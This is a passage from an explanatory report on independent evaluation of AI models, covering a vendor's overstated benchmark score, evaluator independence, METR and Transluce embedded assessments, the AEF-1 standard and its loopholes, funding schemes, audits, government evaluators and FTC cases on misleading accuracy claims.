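The advertised 71% comes from Larch's best run. Under the registered plan, the main result should be the average, which is 138 tasks out of 200, or 69%. Birch averaged 130, or 65%, so Larch's lead is 4 points.

Most of that lead comes from the faulty tasks. Without them, Larch solved 127 of 188 tasks (67.6%) and Birch solved 125 (66.5%). The remaining difference is two tasks, while Larch's score varied by eight tasks between runs. A reader could reasonably conclude that the two agents are about equally good, even though every number in Larch's advertisement was accurate.

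Larch could still have tried its agent on the secret tasks many times before 1 March, and its engineers could have written those tasks with their own product in mind. Readers could rule out both only if someone other than Larch had written the tasks and kept custody of them.

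## Who can evaluate independently, and who should pay?

Anyone who took over writing and keeping Larch's tasks would still need a salary, computers and access to Larch's agent. A company that supplied any of these could use it to influence the result.

### What independence has to cover

Money is the most obvious link between an evaluator and a company it tests, but there are others.

| Link | How it could affect a result |
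|---|---|
| Money | The company can decline to pay for another test |
| Ownership | The evaluator's owner may gain if the tested product does well, or if a rival's does badly |
| Staff | An evaluator may hold shares in the company or hope for a job there |
| Access | The company decides which models, tools and records the evaluator sees |
| Publication | The company can delay a report or remove evidence from it |

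*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It adds that evaluators must be able to repeat a test and keep testing over time. An organisation that can publish whatever it likes therefore still falls short if a company can stop its testing by cancelling its account.

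Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in a 2025 international test of AI agents. Its researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no record shows that Kenya ran any models. The documents don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test if it had doubted the result.

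Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes not depending on suppliers. But the finding also applies to most leaderboards, because they reach closed models through services that the models' makers control.

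### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators study safety and don't rank models, but the published terms show how much freedom a lab will give an outsider.

Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free tokens for the work.

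METR had much less freedom to publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

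METR also relied on Anthropic's own version of a public capability index to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That version gave a figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

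In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators "employee-like access." In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. The terms were narrower than promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
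|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Fee | None | None |
| Computing | Free tokens from Anthropic | OpenAI pays |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | The same, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

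OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, including any findings that the public can't see.

The founder of another safety research group, Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research can ask to speak to employees who aren't on an approved list, but it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them. That rule might well discourage an employee from disclosing something that would embarrass OpenAI.

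Some terms that make sense for safety assessments would be harmful on a leaderboard. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a lab given the same delay on a benchmark could retrain its model on its weak points before the score appeared.

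### A standard written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for this work. It published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. Its main conditions are these:

- **Control.** The company whose system is under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
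- **Equity.** The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in it.
- **Employment.** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.
- **Access.** The evaluator needs to be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. It also needs enough computing and time.
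- **Autonomy.** The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

The rules prohibit control but require only disclosure of equity and employment ties. Under the prohibition, no vendor's ranking of its own product could count as independent. It is less clear whether Scale AI's rankings of Meta's models could, because that depends on whether Meta's 49% stake in Scale amounts to control.

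Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Both organisations therefore helped write the standard they report against. Their involvement has some value, because they know better than most people what a lab will agree to.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter setting out stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside labs. Under these conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab and accept no reward that depends on their findings. The lab should be able to redact a report only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an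 unflattering report.

The heads of Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which both rank models, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Artificial Analysis sells private tests to AI companies, so it might not qualify as a safety evaluator inside one of its larger customers. The letter doesn't cover leaderboards, so there is no contradiction, but leaderboards have commercial ties that the signatories consider unacceptable in a safety evaluator.

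### Loopholes in AEF-1

The Forum's members soon faced questions about their own conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an evaluator of oil companies who had similar connections to that industry.

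The post shows that the connections exist but gives no example of one changing a finding. It is also unclear which way they would bias a report, since a donor who owns shares in a lab might prefer a reassuring one, while a charity worried about AI catastrophes might prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman anticipates this objection, arguing that public trust depends on appearances as well as actual influence. Bak-Coleman discloses no financial stake in the dispute but is hostile to the cause many of these evaluators serve, calling predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims".

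People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. That led to a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The clauses at issue mostly support its criticisms, although AEF-1 also has a general rule requiring evaluators to clearly disclose relevant conflicts.

| Criticism | What the clause covers | Does the criticism hold? |
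|---|---|---|
| It ignores past jobs and consulting | Staff who "simultaneously" work for the tested company or a direct competitor | Yes, unless the general rule applies |
| It ignores job offers | The same | Yes, unless the general rule applies |
| A competitor may control the evaluator | The ban on control names only the tested company, but the evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake | Yes |
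| The hope of future access can influence a report | The ban on control doesn't stop a lab from choosing another evaluator next time | Yes, but a standard for evaluators can't force a lab to invite anyone back |
| Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | The ban on control doesn't mention donors who own shares in the tested company | Probably, unless the general rule applies |

METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates the checklist's gap on job offers. Bak-Coleman writes that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" on simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, and METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist didn't specifically require it. The disclosure let readers take the conflict into account, but it didn't remove the evaluator's incentive.

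In another case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then received credit on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list the recent job. Scientific journals generally set a period for such disclosures, and *PNAS* uses 48 months. For a report published now, that period would start in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, so it would cover almost anyone who has worked at a lab during the chatbot boom. Requiring evaluators to disclose these jobs would be a very small burden, but banning people who held them could exclude many of those who know how the models work.

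Competitor ownership matters for OpenAI's pilot because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't require Goodfire to withdraw. Any bias would presumably run against OpenAI, which chose Goodfire anyway. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. US heart associations let people with similar ties join the discussion but not vote on recommendations the ties affect.

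An evaluator's dependence on the lab for future access may be the hardest problem to fix. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the next. It has promised to publish which requests OpenAI refuses, which would make it easier to see if OpenAI punished a critical report by restricting access. A lab could still reward a gentle report with better access, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether access would have improved anyway.

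Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gives shares in a lab to a sister before testing it. The Forum doesn't appear to have replied publicly in the two days after the second post. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so a contract may close some gaps in the standard.

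### Five ways to pay

Every source of money gives an evaluator someone to please.

| Who pays | What the evaluator might do to keep the money |
|---|---|
| The developer | Go easy on that developer |
| Philanthropists | Study what donors worry about, and avoid harming their investments |
| A pooled industry fund | Go easy on the industry as a whole |
| Subscribers | Publish rankings that change often, and keep the useful details behind a paywall |
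| A government | Favour domestic companies and the government's current priorities |

When a developer pays for a test, its other business with the evaluator can create a bigger conflict of interest than the fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Companies that publish rankings and also sell private tests to labs have a similar problem. A contract can help, as it did when Epoch AI accepted money from xAI but kept the right to publish any result.

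Evaluators funded by donations don't need paying customers. METR is funded this way, and lists among its supporters the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Having many donors makes METR less dependent on any one of them. But readers can't learn from a list of donors which AI companies those donors have invested in, and METR still gets access and tokens from the labs. Adan and colleagues count a grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, but count free credits from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control.

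Subscriptions make an evaluator less dependent on labs, but a company with a paywall can't publish everything an outsider would need to check its work.

#### The pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies each pay a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%, into a common AI Assessment Fund. Large developers were spending $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large US companies. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no lab could hire a lenient one.

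An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve their methods and assign them to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money, and charities could add more.

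Paying assessors through a shared fund reduces how much one can lose by criticising a lab. Suppose five labs each spend $20 million a year, and the total is divided equally among twenty assessors, so that each earns $5 million. If an assessor gets its whole income from one lab, a harsh report could cost it all $5 million. If the money comes through a fund and the criticised lab stops contributing, each assessor loses $1 million. But the other nineteen assessors lose that money too, which gives them a reason to wish the report had been milder.

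That danger would be smaller if contributions were compulsory, but the proposal relies on companies' commitment. The Frontier Model Forum says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate", which falls far short of letting a fund decide. The fund also couldn't make a lab give access to the assessor the fund had picked. Koivula worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Tlaie at SaferAI, which develops ways to measure such risks and could plausibly apply for the fund's money.

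A pooled fund would be easier to set up for capability rankings than for safety assessments, because anyone can buy access to a released model. It would also be affordable. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests cost about $40,000, so a single contribution of $10 million would pay for 250 such rounds. Writing good tasks costs more than running the tests. The 150 tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode took over 6,000 hours to write, or about $900,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The same contribution would still pay for about eleven such sets.

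The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) makes a related proposal, for a body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. It objects that safety claims now rest on tests by the companies themselves or by outsiders the companies select. Funding evaluators through donations can't stop companies from selecting them. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided to give METR access.

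### What carries over from safety audits

Researchers at 28 institutions, including MIT, Stanford and Apollo Research, have proposed regular audits of AI developers. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises their eight principles, which include independence, access to information and continuous monitoring. The proposal's lead author, Brundage, heads an institute that former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for such audits, so the institute would matter more if they became common.

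The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. According to RockCyber, a cybersecurity firm, the paper recommends AAL-1 now for developers of the most advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

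These audits concern claims about safety and security, so only part of the scheme suits a leaderboard. How well a lab protects its model from theft has no bearing on the model's mathematics score, but access to private records would be very useful. Outsiders still can't establish whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, or how many of Meta's 27 private variants were candidates for its Llama 4 launch. An auditor who could read the companies' training and testing records could probably answer both questions.

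RockCyber advises buyers to use the principle without the labels, and to ask whether an assessor saw non-public information or only what the vendor had published. A leaderboard could report what the assessor had access to for each score. One score might rest on the developer's own figures, another on an outsider's rerun, and a third on a rerun plus an inspection of the training data.

An inspection would work only if the lab couldn't limit it partway through. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that both sides agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins. It also warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the review. Under Transluce's contract, by contrast, OpenAI decides on any further access requests as the work proceeds.

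### Governments as evaluators

A public body has no product in the ranking and doesn't need a lab's fees. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since shifted its focus to the science of measurement. It issued guidance on testing in July 2026.

Its members have also considered how much an evaluator should publish. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details that would help attackers or contaminate the test. This is close to the compromise of keeping the questions secret and making the design public. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to start by identifying the decision their results will inform.

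Guidance doesn't give anyone access to a model, but EU law can. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its maker complies with the law or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint experts to do the evaluation, and Article 68 requires them to be independent of every provider of AI systems or models. This is stricter than AEF-1, which allows a competitor's stake if the evaluator discloses it. A company also can't refuse another evaluation because it disliked the Commission's earlier findings.

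The Act mentions access through a model's public interface and through further technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed the change, says a draft of the detailed rules adds the model's weights, the machines it runs on and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators need, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These powers exist to enforce the Act, so they won't produce a public ranking of models by coding ability.

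Governments can have a national stake in the result. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security. The commerce secretary presented the report as evidence of American dominance in AI.

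The conclusion may well be right, since American labs led most rankings at the time. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so others can test the same models. But a government that wants its own companies to win must choose the tasks, settings and presentation, just as a vendor does. A joint test by several countries would be more convincing, particularly if a country with no major AI lab ran the models.

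### Misleading scores and the law

The US Federal Trade Commission has already acted against companies that exaggerated their AI's accuracy. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. According to the complaint, the company's best algorithm was outside the top 100 in NIST's tests. In April 2025 the commission accused Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general content. Both companies settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

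IntelliVision's claim was a comparison with competitors, much like a vendor's claim to have the best code reviewer, although neither case concerned a leaderboard for language models. In both cases, the commission could compare the company's claim with someone else's result. It would find it harder to check a score on a benchmark that only the company can run.

Many vendors' claims are also literally true, such as first place in a category with three bugs, but a true statement can still break US law if it leaves a misleading impression. EU law is stricter about comparisons with a competitor, which must be objective and cover relevant, representative and verifiable features. A vendor that advertises a win over a named rival on a secret test could have trouble meeting the requirement that the comparison be verifiable.
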